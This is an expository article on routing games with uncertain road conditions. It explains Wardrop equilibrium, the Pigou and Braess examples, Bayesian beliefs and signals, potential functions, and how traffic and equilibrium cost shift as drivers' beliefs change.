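# Routing games with uncertain edge costs: how beliefs about road conditions shape equilibrium

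## Routing games and unknown road conditions

A routing game is a model of traffic in which many drivers choose their own routes through a network and each road becomes slower as more of them use it. In the basic model, every driver knows how the travel time on each road depends on traffic. In a routing game with uncertain costs, travel times also depend on conditions that drivers do not observe when they set out, such as an accident or ice on a bridge. Drivers then choose routes based on their beliefs about these conditions, so a change in beliefs can change traffic and travel times even when the conditions stay the same.

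Transport planners have long used the basic model to predict where commuters will drive, and so to decide which roads to widen and what tolls to charge (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010, *Wardrop Equilibria*).

### Drivers, costs and equilibrium

A network consists of points, such as junctions, and edges, which are one-way stretches of road between them. In the simplest case, all drivers travel from one origin to one destination, and a route is a chain of edges connecting the two. The model treats traffic as a fluid with a total amount of 1, so x = 1/4 on an edge means that a quarter of all drivers use it. Each driver is a vanishingly small part of the total, so one driver's change of route does not affect travel times, and drivers can take the traffic around them as given.

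Each edge has a cost, which is the time a driver needs to cross it. Most theory on uncertain road conditions uses affine costs of the form a·x + b, where x is the amount of traffic on the edge. The offset b is the travel time when the edge is empty, and the slope a is the time each unit of traffic adds. A long motorway with spare lanes has a large offset and a slope near zero, while a short street over a narrow bridge has a small offset and a steep slope. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its edges.

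A division of traffic is a Wardrop equilibrium if every route in use takes no longer than any other route with the same origin and destination, so no driver can save time by switching. John Wardrop, a British traffic researcher, stated this condition in 1952 along with a second one, now called the system optimum, in which total travel time is lowest. Drivers left to choose their own routes are predicted to reach the equilibrium, while a planner with full control would choose the system optimum.

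An equilibrium always exists when edge costs are continuous and never fall as traffic rises. Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten proved this in 1956 by showing that the equilibrium minimises the sum, over all edges, of the area under the edge's cost curve from zero up to the traffic it carries. This sum is called a potential function. With affine costs, each edge adds a·x²/2 + b·x to the potential and a·x² + b·x to total travel time, and the factor of one half accounts for the whole gap between equilibrium and system optimum. If all slopes are positive, the equilibrium traffic on each edge is also unique. Robert Rosenthal used a potential function in 1973 to prove that similar games with finitely many players also have equilibria.

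### Pigou's two roads

Two roads join the origin to the destination. One is long and never congested, and takes 1 unit of time whatever the traffic. The other is short and narrow, and takes x units, where x is the share of drivers on it. If some drivers take the long road, x is below 1, and each of them would save time by switching to the narrow road. In equilibrium, therefore, everyone takes the narrow road, and every trip takes 1 unit of time.

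A planner minimizing total travel time would send half the drivers down each road. With a share x on the narrow road, total travel time is x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Drivers on the long road still need 1, as in equilibrium, while those on the narrow road now need only 1/2, so nobody is worse off.

Drivers choosing for themselves do not reach this division, because each ignores the delay they impose on others. One more driver on the narrow road spends time x on the trip and adds a combined x to the trips of those already there, so total travel time rises by 2x. The planner stops adding drivers when 2x reaches 1, the travel time on the long road, but drivers keep joining until x reaches 1. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, state the general rule that, for affine costs, the system optimum is the equilibrium that would arise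 if each edge cost 2a·x + b instead of a·x + b.

The economist Arthur Pigou described carts travelling on two such roads in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), but gave no numbers. According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013), Pigou meant the example to illustrate a claim about industries with diminishing returns, and dropped it from the second edition.

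In Pigou's example, the equilibrium cost is 1 and the optimal cost is 3/4, a ratio of 4/3. The price of anarchy is the largest value this ratio can take over a class of networks. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it is exactly 4/3 for networks with affine costs, so no such network, whatever its size or structure, has a higher ratio than Pigou's two-road example.

Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof. Write xₑ for the equilibrium traffic on edge e and yₑ for the traffic on it in the system optimum, and freeze every cost at its equilibrium level. At these frozen costs all drivers are already on a cheapest route, so moving them to the optimal routes cannot lower the total:

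Σ cₑ(xₑ)·xₑ ≤ Σ cₑ(xₑ)·yₑ

The right-hand side adds up the optimal traffic at equilibrium costs, which differ from the costs that this traffic would really meet. On edge e the discrepancy is aₑ·(xₑ − yₑ)·yₑ. The two factors xₑ − yₑ and yₑ add up to xₑ, so their product is at most xₑ²/4, and the discrepancy is at most a quarter of aₑ·xₑ². That in turn is at most a quarter of the edge's share of the equilibrium total, aₑ·xₑ² + bₑ·xₑ. Summing over the edges gives

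equilibrium total ≤ optimal total + ¼ · equilibrium total,

and rearranging gives the factor 4/3.

The bound holds only if costs do not curve upwards too sharply. If the cost of the narrow road is x raised to a high power p, everyone still takes it and has a cost of 1. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) points out that sending a small fraction of drivers the long way round would then bring the average cost close to 0, so the ratio grows without limit as p rises.

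### Braess's network

In Pigou's example, drivers overuse a road that a planner would also use. Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that drivers can even be worse off with a road than without it. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is an English translation of his original German article.

One route goes through a northern junction and the other through a southern junction. On the northern route, the first edge costs x and the second costs 1. On the southern route, the first edge costs 1 and the second costs x. The routes are equally good, so drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. This even split is also the system optimum.

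Now suppose a connecting road is added from the northern junction to the southern one, with cost 0 at any level of traffic. It opens a third route that uses both edges that cost x. At the old division of traffic, this route costs only 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, so drivers start to move to it. If a share m has moved and the rest still split evenly, each of those two edges carries (1 + m)/2. The new route then costs 1 + m and each old route costs (3 + m)/2, so the new route costs less for every m below 1. Everyone ends up on the new route, and every trip costs 2. A driver who went back to an old route would also face a cost of 2, so nobody has a reason to leave.

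The system optimum is still 3/2, since using the connecting road cannot reduce total travel time, and the ratio is again 4/3, the worst case for affine costs and a single origin and destination. As Roughgarden explains, any division of traffic that is possible without a road is also possible with it, so closing roads can never bring the equilibrium below the system optimum of the full network. Braess considers the result counterintuitive rather than truly paradoxical, and on the web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks* attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

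Changing drivers' beliefs can have the same effect here as building the road. If all drivers wrongly thought that the connecting road was closed, they would split evenly and each have a travel time of 3/2. Correctly learning that it was open would raise this to 2.

### States and priors

Researchers model such news by adding a state, the condition of the network. The state determines the edge costs, and drivers do not observe it directly. There are finitely many possible states, such as clear, blocked and icy, and each edge has a cost function for each state.

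*Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022) lets the state change only the offsets, so an edge costs a·x + b in one state and a·x + b′ in another. The motivating examples are weather, roadworks and accidents, and changing the offset is a natural way to model all three. A temporary speed limit or a diversion around a flooded junction adds roughly the same number of minutes to each trip, whether the road is busy or empty. A closed lane fits less well, because the same traffic then has less road, which raises the slope. Fixed slopes also make the mathematics much easier, since a change in belief then only shifts each edge's expected cost by a constant.

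The smallest useful example has two roads and two states. Road 1 costs x₁ when it is clear and x₁ + B when it is blocked, where B is the delay that the blockage adds. Road 2 costs x₂ + 1/2 in either state. Drivers are unsure only about whether road 1 is blocked, and they believe it is blocked with probability p. This example can be solved by hand, and most of the effects of information on traffic appear in it or in small variations of it.

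A belief is a probability distribution over the states, and the prior is the belief that drivers hold before they receive any news. Griesbach and colleagues assume that the prior gives the true probability of each state and that drivers know it. In *Inferring the prior in routing games using public signalling* (2021), the prior is only what drivers believe, and the task is to infer it.

Most models also assume that drivers have a common prior and know that they share it. This prior usually covers the information drivers receive as well as road conditions. *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016) models the state as either an accident or normal conditions, and its common prior is a joint distribution over the state and the reports that drivers receive from their traffic information services. Drivers therefore agree on how often accidents happen and how often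 each service misreports them. John Harsanyi introduced this treatment of private information to game theory in the late 1960s. Under a common prior, two drivers can disagree about a road only if they have received different information. A common prior is a strong assumption for a city where daily commuters share the road with visitors, but it lets a model separate the effect of information from the effect of differences of opinion.

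### The order of events

With the state and the prior in place, one round of the game runs as follows.

1. Chance picks the state, with the probabilities that the prior gives.
2. Drivers may receive a signal, a message whose probability depends on the state. A signal is public if all drivers receive the same one, and private if they may differ.
3. Drivers who receive a signal revise the prior into a posterior, the belief after the news.
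4. Drivers choose the route with the lowest expected cost under their posterior, given the traffic that everyone's choices produce.
5. Drivers travel, and bear the cost that the actual state sets.

In *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026) apply the same sequence to a larger model, in which ordinary drivers share a network with a centrally coordinated fleet and each side receives its own messages. They prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

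Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of a state is the probability that this state occurs together with the signal, divided by the total probability of the signal:

P(state | signal) = P(state) · P(signal | state) / P(signal)

Suppose that road 1 is blocked on 20 days out of 100, and that the radio broadcasts a warning on 90% of blocked days and 10% of clear days. In 100 days there are 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones. A driver who hears a warning should therefore put the probability that the road is blocked at 18/26, or about 0.69. On the other 74 days the radio is silent, and the road is blocked on 2 of them, so silence lowers the probability to about 0.03.

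The average of these two posteriors, weighted by how often they occur (26 days and 74 days), is 0.20, which equals the prior. No signal can change this average, though it can spread beliefs out around the prior. Griesbach and colleagues use this fact to describe every policy of public announcements as a way of splitting the prior into posteriors.

In equilibrium, the roads drivers use have equal expected costs, but their travel times on a particular day can differ considerably. In the two-road example, if drivers share a belief p and use both roads, the expected cost of road 1, x₁ + p·B, equals the cost of road 2. Road 1 is then faster than road 2 by p·B on a clear day and slower by (1 − p)·B on a blocked day. With p = 0.2, road 1 is faster by 0.2·B on most days and slower by 0.8·B on a few, and drivers who cannot tell the days apart have no reason to switch roads.

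## From a belief to an equilibrium

When all drivers share one belief about the state, the uncertain game has the same equilibrium as an ordinary routing game on the same network, with each edge's known cost set to its expected cost.

### Averaging over the states

Write μ for the shared belief and μ(θ) for the probability it gives to state θ. In state θ, an edge costs a·x + b(θ). Drivers choose their routes without knowing the state, so the traffic x on the edge is the same in every state. Its expected cost is therefore

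Σ μ(θ)·(a·x + b(θ)) = a·x + Σ μ(θ)·b(θ),

because the probabilities add up to 1. The last sum is the mean offset, b̄(μ) for short, and it does not depend on traffic.

The expected cost of a route is the sum of the expected costs of its edges, so drivers need only the mean offsets to compare routes. Wardrop's condition is therefore the same as in a game with known costs a·x + b̄(μ). Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2025), in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, call this the average game. They use it for any game with a continuum of players, finitely many actions and finitely many states, including routing games.

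The spread of the offsets does not affect the equilibrium. In an example from *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025), road 1 costs x₁ + 2, and the offset of road 2 is either 9/5 + s or 9/5 − s, with equal probability. The mean offset is 9/5 for every s, so in equilibrium 2/5 of the drivers always take road 1 and each driver expects a cost of 12/5. A planner who could see the state and direct traffic would benefit from the spread, because the lowest possible average cost is 479/200 − s²/8. This is barely below 12/5 when s is 0, and about 2.32 when s is 4/5.

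Correlation between edge costs doesn't affect the equilibrium either. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, and on half of all days ice closes a lane on each bridge, adding 1 to the time it takes to cross. If both bridges freeze on the same days, the route's delay is 0 or 2. If they freeze on opposite days, the delay is always 1. The mean delay is 1 in both cases, so the equilibrium is the same.

Different beliefs can therefore produce the same traffic. A 1/2 chance that an accident adds 1 to a road's travel time has the same effect as a 1/6 chance that it adds 3, because both raise the mean offset by 1/2.

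The averaging also works after a public signal, because all drivers then share the same posterior. For example, if a radio station either broadcasts a warning or stays silent, there are two ordinary games, one for each posterior.

### What the averaging relies on

The argument assumes that drivers are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their mean travel time. *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing* (2014) models drivers who also dislike variance by adding a multiple of the variance to each edge's mean cost.

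It also assumes that delays add up along a route. If two blockages on the same route had a single detour around both, the delay from the pair would be less than the sum of the separate delays. The expected delay would then depend on how often the blockages occur together, so correlation would matter again.

All drivers must also hold the same belief. Two groups with different beliefs would assign different mean offsets to the same edge, so no single ordinary game would describe both.

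Finally, total traffic must not vary with the state. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, study the case in which it does. In their example, the travel time on one road equals the traffic on it, and the other road always takes 5/6. Total traffic is 1 on half of all days and 1/2 on the rest. If it were always at its average of 3/4, everyone would take the first road and have a travel time of 3/4. But more people drive on busy days, so someone driving today should put the probability of a busy day at 2/3, not 1/2. If everyone takes the first road, that driver expects a travel time of 2/3·1 + 1/3·1/2 = 5/6, the same as on the other road, rather than 3/4.

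Their general formula shows where the difference comes from. Let d(θ) be total traffic in state θ, x the share of people who choose the edge, and c its cost function, and count a person who stays at home as having a cost of 0. The expected cost of the edge is then

Σ μ(θ)·d(θ)·c(d(θ)·x).

When c(x) = a·x + b, the slope a is multiplied by the mean of d(θ)², which grows with the spread of demand even if mean demand stays the same.

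### The potential function under a belief

Once the belief has turned the uncertain game into an ordinary one, the potential function of Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten applies to it. For a division of traffic x, it is

Φ(x) = Σ ∫₀^xₑ (aₑ·t + b̄ₑ(μ)) dt = Σ (aₑ·xₑ²/2 + b̄ₑ(μ)·xₑ),

where both sums run over the edges. This is also the average of the potentials of the separate states, weighted by the belief. Griesbach and colleagues state the result for public signals: a division of traffic is an equilibrium under μ exactly when it minimises this function.

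To see why, move a small amount of traffic ε from a route P to a route Q. On each edge that belongs only to Q, the potential rises by about ε times the edge's expected cost. On each edge that belongs only to P, it falls by about ε times the expected cost, and edges on both routes are unaffected. The total change is therefore about

ε·(expected cost of Q − expected cost of P).

At a minimum of the potential, no such move can lower it, so no route in use costs more than an alternative. That is Wardrop's condition. Conversely, at an equilibrium no small move of traffic lowers the potential to first order. Since the potential is convex (bowl-shaped), the equilibrium must then minimize it.

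At least one equilibrium exists. There are finitely many routes, and the shares of traffic on them are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so the possible divisions of traffic form a closed and bounded set. A continuous function reaches its minimum on such a set. The potential is continuous, so some division of traffic minimizes it, and that division is an equilibrium.

For uniqueness, suppose that all slopes are positive and that x and x′ are two equilibria. Both minimise the potential, so both give it the same value. Now consider the division halfway between them, which sends half of the drivers according to x and half according to x′. For any two numbers u and v,

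((u + v)/2)² = (u² + v²)/2 − (u − v)²/4,

so the potential at the halfway point equals the minimum value less

Σ aₑ·(xₑ − x′ₑ)²/8.

If x and x′ differed on any edge, this sum would be positive and the potential at the halfway point would be below its minimum, which is impossible. So the two equilibria have the same traffic on every edge.

Equilibria with the same traffic on every edge may still assign drivers to routes differently. Suppose that every trip crosses a river and then a railway, with two identical bridges over each, and that half of the traffic uses each bridge. Whether the drivers from the left river bridge all take the left railway bridge or all take the right one, the traffic on each bridge is the same. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (2015) points out that this can happen in general, even when every edge's cost strictly increases with traffic.

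If some slopes are zero, even the traffic on an edge may not be unique. For example, if two parallel roads each take time 1 whatever the traffic, every split between them is an equilibrium. But *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) proves that travel times are the same in all equilibria, as long as costs never fall when traffic rises. The potential is at its minimum everywhere on the line between two equilibria, which is possible only if each edge's cost is constant between its two traffic levels.

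The equilibrium cost is therefore a well-defined function of the belief:

C(μ) = Σ xₑ·(aₑ·xₑ + b̄ₑ(μ)),

where x is the equilibrium traffic under μ. With total traffic 1, C(μ) is also the expected cost of each driver. Anyone who decides what to tell drivers can then predict a single outcome from each announcement, which is why Ambrogio and colleagues, in their paper on coordinated fleets, stress the importance of uniqueness.

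### Solving the two-road example

In the two-road example, the mean offset is p·B on road 1, which drivers believe is blocked with probability p, and 1/2 on road 2. If drivers use both roads, the expected costs must be equal:

x₁ + p·B = (1 − x₁) + 1/2.

This gives x₁ = 3/4 − p·B/2, and each driver's expected cost is 3/4 + p·B/2.

The potential leads to the same answer. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is 2·x₁ + p·B − 3/2, the expected cost of road 1 minus that of road 2. If p·B is at most 3/2, the minimum is at x₁ = 3/4 − p·B/2, where the derivative is zero. If p·B is above 3/2, the derivative is positive for every x₁ between 0 and 1, so the minimum is at x₁ = 0 and nobody takes road 1.

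If a blockage adds B = 1, drivers use both roads at every belief p. The share on road 1 is x₁ = 3/4 − p/2, and the expected cost is 3/4 + p/2. If a blockage adds B = 3, the share is 3/4 − 3p/2 and the expected cost is 3/4 + 3p/2 until p reaches 1/2. For larger p, everyone takes road 2 and the cost stays at 3/2.

| Probability p that road 1 is blocked | Share on road 1, B = 1 | Expected cost, B = 1 | Share on road 1, B = 3 | Expected cost, B = 3 |
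|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.5 |

When the radio station from the previous section broadcasts a warning, p is 18/26, and with B = 1 about 40% of drivers take road 1. When it is silent, p is 2/74 and about 74% take road 1.

At p = 0, a planner would send 5/8 of the drivers down road 1, for an average cost of 23/32, or about 0.72. In equilibrium, 3/4 of them take road 1, and the average cost is 0.75.

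With B = 1 and p = 1/2, half of the drivers take each road, and both roads have an expected cost of 1. Road 2 always has a cost of 1, but road 1 has a cost of 1/2 on a clear day and 3/2 on a blocked day. So on any given day, half of the drivers would have done better on the other road.

The gap can be much wider when B = 3. If p = 0.6, nobody takes road 1, although it is clear on two days out of five. On those days a single driver who took it would need no time, while everyone on road 2 needs 3/2. Given what they know, the drivers are right to avoid road 1, because its expected cost when empty is 1.8, which is more than 3/2.

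C(μ) is the average travel time that drivers expect, and it matches the real average only if their belief matches the real frequencies. Suppose B = 1 and drivers believe p = 1/2, but road 1 is blocked on only one day in ten. Traffic still splits evenly, because the split depends only on the belief. Road 1 then takes 0.6 on average and road 2 takes 1, so the average trip takes 0.8, not the expected 1.

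### Uncertain slopes

The state can also change an edge's slope, as a closed lane does. Averaging still works, because traffic is the same in every state. The expected cost is

(Σ μ(θ)·a(θ))·x + Σ μ(θ)·b(θ),

so the ordinary game now has a mean slope as well as a mean offset on each edge. Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, use a model of this kind, with parallel roads on which both slope and offset depend on the state. A storm that raises a road's slope and its offset together needs no special treatment, since correlation between the two drops out of the expected cost. The proof of uniqueness also carries over, provided that every mean slope is positive.

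The equilibrium responds differently to a change in belief, however. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, describe two routes that both take 20 when empty. Route 2 has slope 2, while route 1 has slope 1 on a normal day and slope 3 after an incident, which has probability p. The mean slope of route 1 is 1 + 2p, so drivers without further information divide themselves so that (1 + 2p)·x₁ = 2·(1 − x₁), which gives

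x₁ = 2/(3 + 2p).

This share falls from 2/3 at p = 0 to 2/5 at p = 1, but not linearly. At p = 1/2 it is 0.5, whereas a straight line would give 8/15, or about 0.53. When only offsets are uncertain, traffic is piecewise linear in the belief, as in the two-road example.

The averaging does not require affine costs either. An edge's expected cost is the average of its cost curves across states, whatever their shape. The equilibrium then depends on the whole averaged curve, whereas with affine costs each edge's average slope and intercept are enough.

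### Finitely many drivers

So far each driver has been a vanishingly small part of the traffic. When the number of drivers is finite, a driver who changes road adds noticeably to the traffic there and has to take this into account. *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) defines such a game, where the slopes and offsets of the costs both depend on the state. If drivers share a belief and each picks a single route, averaging the slopes and offsets over that belief gives an ordinary game, as before.

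Such a game always has a pure equilibrium, in which each driver picks one route for certain and no driver can lower their expected cost by switching. The proof uses Rosenthal's potential, which is a sum over edges. An edge used by k drivers contributes its expected cost with one driver, plus its expected cost with two drivers, and so on up to k. A driver who leaves an edge removes the last of these terms, which is the driver's expected cost there, and a driver who joins an edge adds a term equal to their expected cost there. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's own expected cost. There are finitely many ways to assign drivers to routes, so one of them has the lowest potential, and in it no driver can gain by switching. If drivers keep switching one at a time, each lowering their own expected cost, they must eventually reach an equilibrium.

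Koessler and colleagues recount that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named games with this property "potential games" in 1996, and that William Sandholm later extended the idea to games with a continuum of players.

With finitely many drivers, the equilibrium need no longer be unique. Take the two-road example with B = 1 and p = 1/4, and let four drivers each count for 1/4 of the traffic. If two of them take road 1, its expected cost is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and road 2 costs 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. A driver who moved from road 2 to road 1 would raise the expected cost there to 1, so nobody gains by moving. If three drivers take road 1, its expected cost is 1 and road 2 costs 3/4, but a driver who moved from road 1 to road 2 would still have a cost of 1. Both divisions are therefore equilibria, with average costs of 7/8 and 15/16, and Rosenthal's potential is 3 in each.

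This example depends on an exact tie, and the two averages are close. In larger networks, the equilibria can be much further apart. Roughgarden's *Routing Games* gives an example with three junctions, u, v and w, and four drivers, one each travelling from u to v, u to w, v to w and w to v. Each of these four direct edges has a cost equal to the number of drivers on it, and the edges back to u cost nothing. If everyone drives directly, each driver has a cost of 1 and the total is 4. If everyone goes through the third junction, the costs are 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the total is 10. This is also an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the direct edge would share it with the drivers already there and save nothing. The ratio of the two totals, 5/2, is well above the limit of 4/3 that holds for a continuum of drivers with affine costs.

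A pure equilibrium may not exist when drivers count for different amounts of traffic, such as a car and a convoy of lorries. Roughgarden describes a network with two drivers, one carrying twice as much traffic as the other, in which at least one driver can always do better by switching routes. Some of the costs in this network grow with the square of the traffic. If all costs are affine, a pure equilibrium exists even when drivers differ in size. This remains true under uncertainty because an average of affine costs is affine.

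When there are several equilibria, a belief no longer determines a single cost, so a modeller has to specify which equilibrium drivers will reach. In *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021) study drivers who each choose a single road. For their algorithms, they assume that drivers reach the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. Such an equilibrium can be found quickly when every route is a single road. In general networks, finding even one pure equilibrium is as hard as the hardest problems in PLS, a class of search problems solved by making small improvements until none is left.

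These complications matter less as the number of drivers grows. In the two-road example with n drivers, each counting for 1/n of the traffic, when nobody wants to switch, the share on road 1 is within 1/(2n) of 3/4 − p·B/2, as long as that value is far enough from 0 for drivers to use both roads. With four drivers the share can be 1/2 or 3/4, which is why there were two equilibria above, but with a thousand drivers it is within 0.0005 of the prediction for a continuum. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves a more general result for games in which each driver travels only with some probability. As that probability shrinks and the number of drivers grows, any limit of the expected traffic is a Wardrop equilibrium of a game with a continuum of drivers.

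## How the equilibrium moves as the belief changes

When a radio warning changes what drivers believe, some of them choose a different road. If the state affects only the offsets, traffic and equilibrium cost change linearly with the belief, except for a kink wherever a road comes into or goes out of use. Griesbach and colleagues prove this in their paper on public signals, both for a single origin and destination and for several.

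### Solving for a known set of active edges

T_v denotes the lowest expected travel time from the origin to node v at equilibrium. An edge from v to w is active if it lies on a fastest route from the origin, which means that T_w − T_v equals the edge's expected travel time. Every edge that carries traffic is active, but an active edge can be empty if other routes are equally fast.

Once the set of active edges is known, linear equations describe the equilibrium:

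- For each active edge e from v to w, T_w − T_v = aₑ·xₑ + b̄ₑ(μ).
- At each junction, as much traffic leaves as arrives. One unit of traffic leaves the origin and one unit reaches the destination.
- At the origin, T = 0.

The edge equations give xₑ = (T_w − T_v − b̄ₑ(μ))/aₑ. Substituting this into the traffic balance leaves one equation per node, with only the travel times as unknowns. In the two-road example with B = 3 and both roads active, the only unknown is the travel time T to the destination. The traffic arriving there is (T − 3p) + (T − 1/2), which must equal 1, so T = 3/4 + 3p/2.

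In a larger network, the coefficients of the travel times form a matrix known as a graph Laplacian, in which each active edge has the weight 1/a. The diagonal entry for node v is the total weight of the edges at v, and the entry for a neighbouring node is minus the weight of the edge between them. Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand*, work with the same matrix and draw on a method for electrical circuits. An edge behaves like a resistor whose resistance is the slope a, with traffic as the current and T as the voltage. (The proof by Griesbach and colleagues puts a in place of 1/a. This is a slip, but a harmless one, because the argument needs only positive weights.)

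These equations have exactly one solution. Suppose that there were two, and let z_v be the difference between their travel times at node v. The offsets are the same in both, so they cancel, and z satisfies the node equations with zero on the right-hand side. Multiplying each node's equation by z_v and adding them up gives

Σ (z_w − z_v)²/aₑ = 0,

where the sum runs over the active edges. Each term is at least zero, so every term is zero, and z is the same at both ends of every active edge. Active edges connect every node to the origin, where z = 0, so z is zero everywhere and the two solutions are identical.

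The belief enters these equations only through the mean offsets, which are linear in μ. As long as the set of active edges stays the same, the traffic on each edge and the travel time at the destination, C(μ), are therefore also linear in μ. If the state also changed the slopes, the matrix would depend on the belief, which is why traffic followed a curve in the earlier example with an uncertain slope.

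### Where the lines bend

A set of active edges remains correct as long as its solution puts no negative traffic on any edge and no inactive edge offers a shortcut. Both conditions are linear inequalities in the belief μ, so the beliefs that satisfy them form a region with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points. So if a belief moves in a straight line and a set of active edges stops being correct, that set never becomes correct again further along the line.

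With two states, each active set therefore occupies a single interval of probabilities. In the two-road example with B = 3, both roads are active up to p = 1/2, and the cost rises by 3/2 per unit of p. At p = 1/2, road 1 is empty. Beyond that point, the equations for two active roads would give road 1 negative traffic, so only road 2 remains active and the cost stops rising.

Roads can also come into use as the belief changes. Griesbach and colleagues give an example with three parallel roads. Drivers use only one road when the probability of the second state is below 1/4. They start using a second road at 1/4 and a third at 2/5. They stop using the first road at 3/4, and above 4/5 they all use the third.

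With three states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and the regions are pieces of it. Suppose road 1 can be clear, blocked or icy, a blockage adds 3 to its cost, ice adds 2, and road 2 is unchanged. Drivers use both roads as long as three times the probability of a blockage plus twice the probability of ice is below 3/2. The boundary is a straight line across the triangle, from the belief with probability 1/2 of a blockage and no chance of ice to the belief with probability 3/4 of ice and no chance of a blockage. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games over the Multivariate Demand Space* (2026) describes the same kind of flat boundaries for affine costs when beliefs are fixed and the amounts of traffic between several origins and destinations vary.

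At a kink, the rate of change is different on each side. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) assumes the equilibrium is not at a kink when it computes the response to small changes in a network. It also warns that the derivatives are reliable only near the point where they are computed. In the two-road example, a planner who measured the response at p = 0.45 would predict that a rise to p = 0.6 adds 0.225 to each trip, but it adds only 0.075.

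### More expected delay on an edge never attracts traffic to it

Suppose that a change of belief moves the mean offsets from b to b′, and that the equilibrium traffic moves from x to x′. The proof of the 4/3 bound froze all costs at their equilibrium levels and moved drivers to other routes, which could not lower the total. The same step works here in both directions. At the costs of the old equilibrium, moving drivers to the new division of traffic saves nothing:

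Σ (aₑ·xₑ + bₑ)·(x′ₑ − xₑ) ≥ 0.

At the costs of the new equilibrium, moving them back saves nothing either:

Σ (aₑ·x′ₑ + b′ₑ)·(xₑ − x′ₑ) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

Σ (b′ₑ − bₑ)·(x′ₑ − xₑ) ≤ −Σ aₑ·(x′ₑ − xₑ)².

The right-hand side is never positive, so overall, traffic moves away from the edges whose expected offsets rise most.

If only edge e becomes worse, by an amount δ, the left-hand side of the inequality is δ·(x′ₑ − xₑ), so traffic on e cannot rise. If traffic on e stays the same, the left-hand side is zero, and no other edge's traffic can change either. Traffic on e can fall by at most δ/aₑ, because a larger drop would violate the inequality. Drivers who leave e can therefore at most offset the extra delay for those who stay, so the edge's expected cost never falls.

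When several offsets change at once, an edge can become worse and still gain traffic, because the law restricts only the sum over edges. For example, if snow adds 1 to the cost of road 1 and 2 to the cost of road 2, some drivers move to road 1.

When p rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in the two-road example with B = 3, the offset of road 1 rises by 0.6 and its share falls from 0.15 to 0, so the left-hand side is −0.09. Road 2 gains the 0.15 that road 1 loses, so the right-hand side is −0.045. The two sides are equal as long as the active set does not change, but here they differ because road 1 drops out before p reaches 0.6.

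The law also limits how far traffic can move. Combined with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it gives

Σ aₑ·(x′ₑ − xₑ)² ≤ Σ (b′ₑ − bₑ)²/aₑ,

so a small change of belief can move only a little traffic, even across a kink. Steep slopes make the limit tighter, because a few extra cars on a narrow street soon put others off. *Convex Duality in Perturbed Utility Route Choice* (2026) derives an explicit bound on changes in traffic for a related model, in which a convex term added to the cost of each link spreads travellers over several routes.

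A belief about two states shifts offsets in the same way as a tax on emissions. Griesbach, Harks and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks*, study a price λ that adds λ·gₑ to the cost of each edge e, where gₑ is the emission from driving along it. They prove that total emissions Σ gₑ·xₑ never rise when the price does. With two states, the believed probability p of the second state, such as a storm, replaces λ, and the extra delay dₑ that this state causes on edge e replaces gₑ. So as drivers think a storm more likely, the total extra delay it would cause on the routes they choose, Σ dₑ·xₑ, never rises.

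This result relies on delays that do not depend on traffic. The carbon-pricing paper gives an example based on Braess's network where the emission per car on some roads depends on how many cars use them. Total emissions are 7 for prices between 0 and 1/6, and 8 for prices above 1/2. A state that changes slopes, as a closed lane does, also adds a delay that depends on traffic. The total delay from a closure can then rise even as drivers come to think the closure is more likely.

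### Other edges, and the cost of the trip

The law determines the direction in which traffic changes on the edge that becomes worse. Other edges can gain or lose traffic, and the equilibrium cost can rise or fall.

Griesbach and colleagues study a version of Braess's network in which only the connecting road depends on the state, costing 0 in one state and 1 in the other. Drivers believe that it costs 1 with probability q. When q is below 1/2, drivers use all three routes. The two edges with cost x each carry 1 − q, the two edges with cost 1 each carry q, and the connecting road carries 1 − 2q. Every trip has an expected cost of 2 − q. When q is at least 1/2, nobody uses the connecting road, drivers split evenly between the other two routes, and the expected cost is 3/2.

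| Probability q that the connecting road costs 1 | Traffic on the connecting road | Traffic on each edge that costs x | Traffic on each edge that costs 1 | Equilibrium cost | Minimum of the potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
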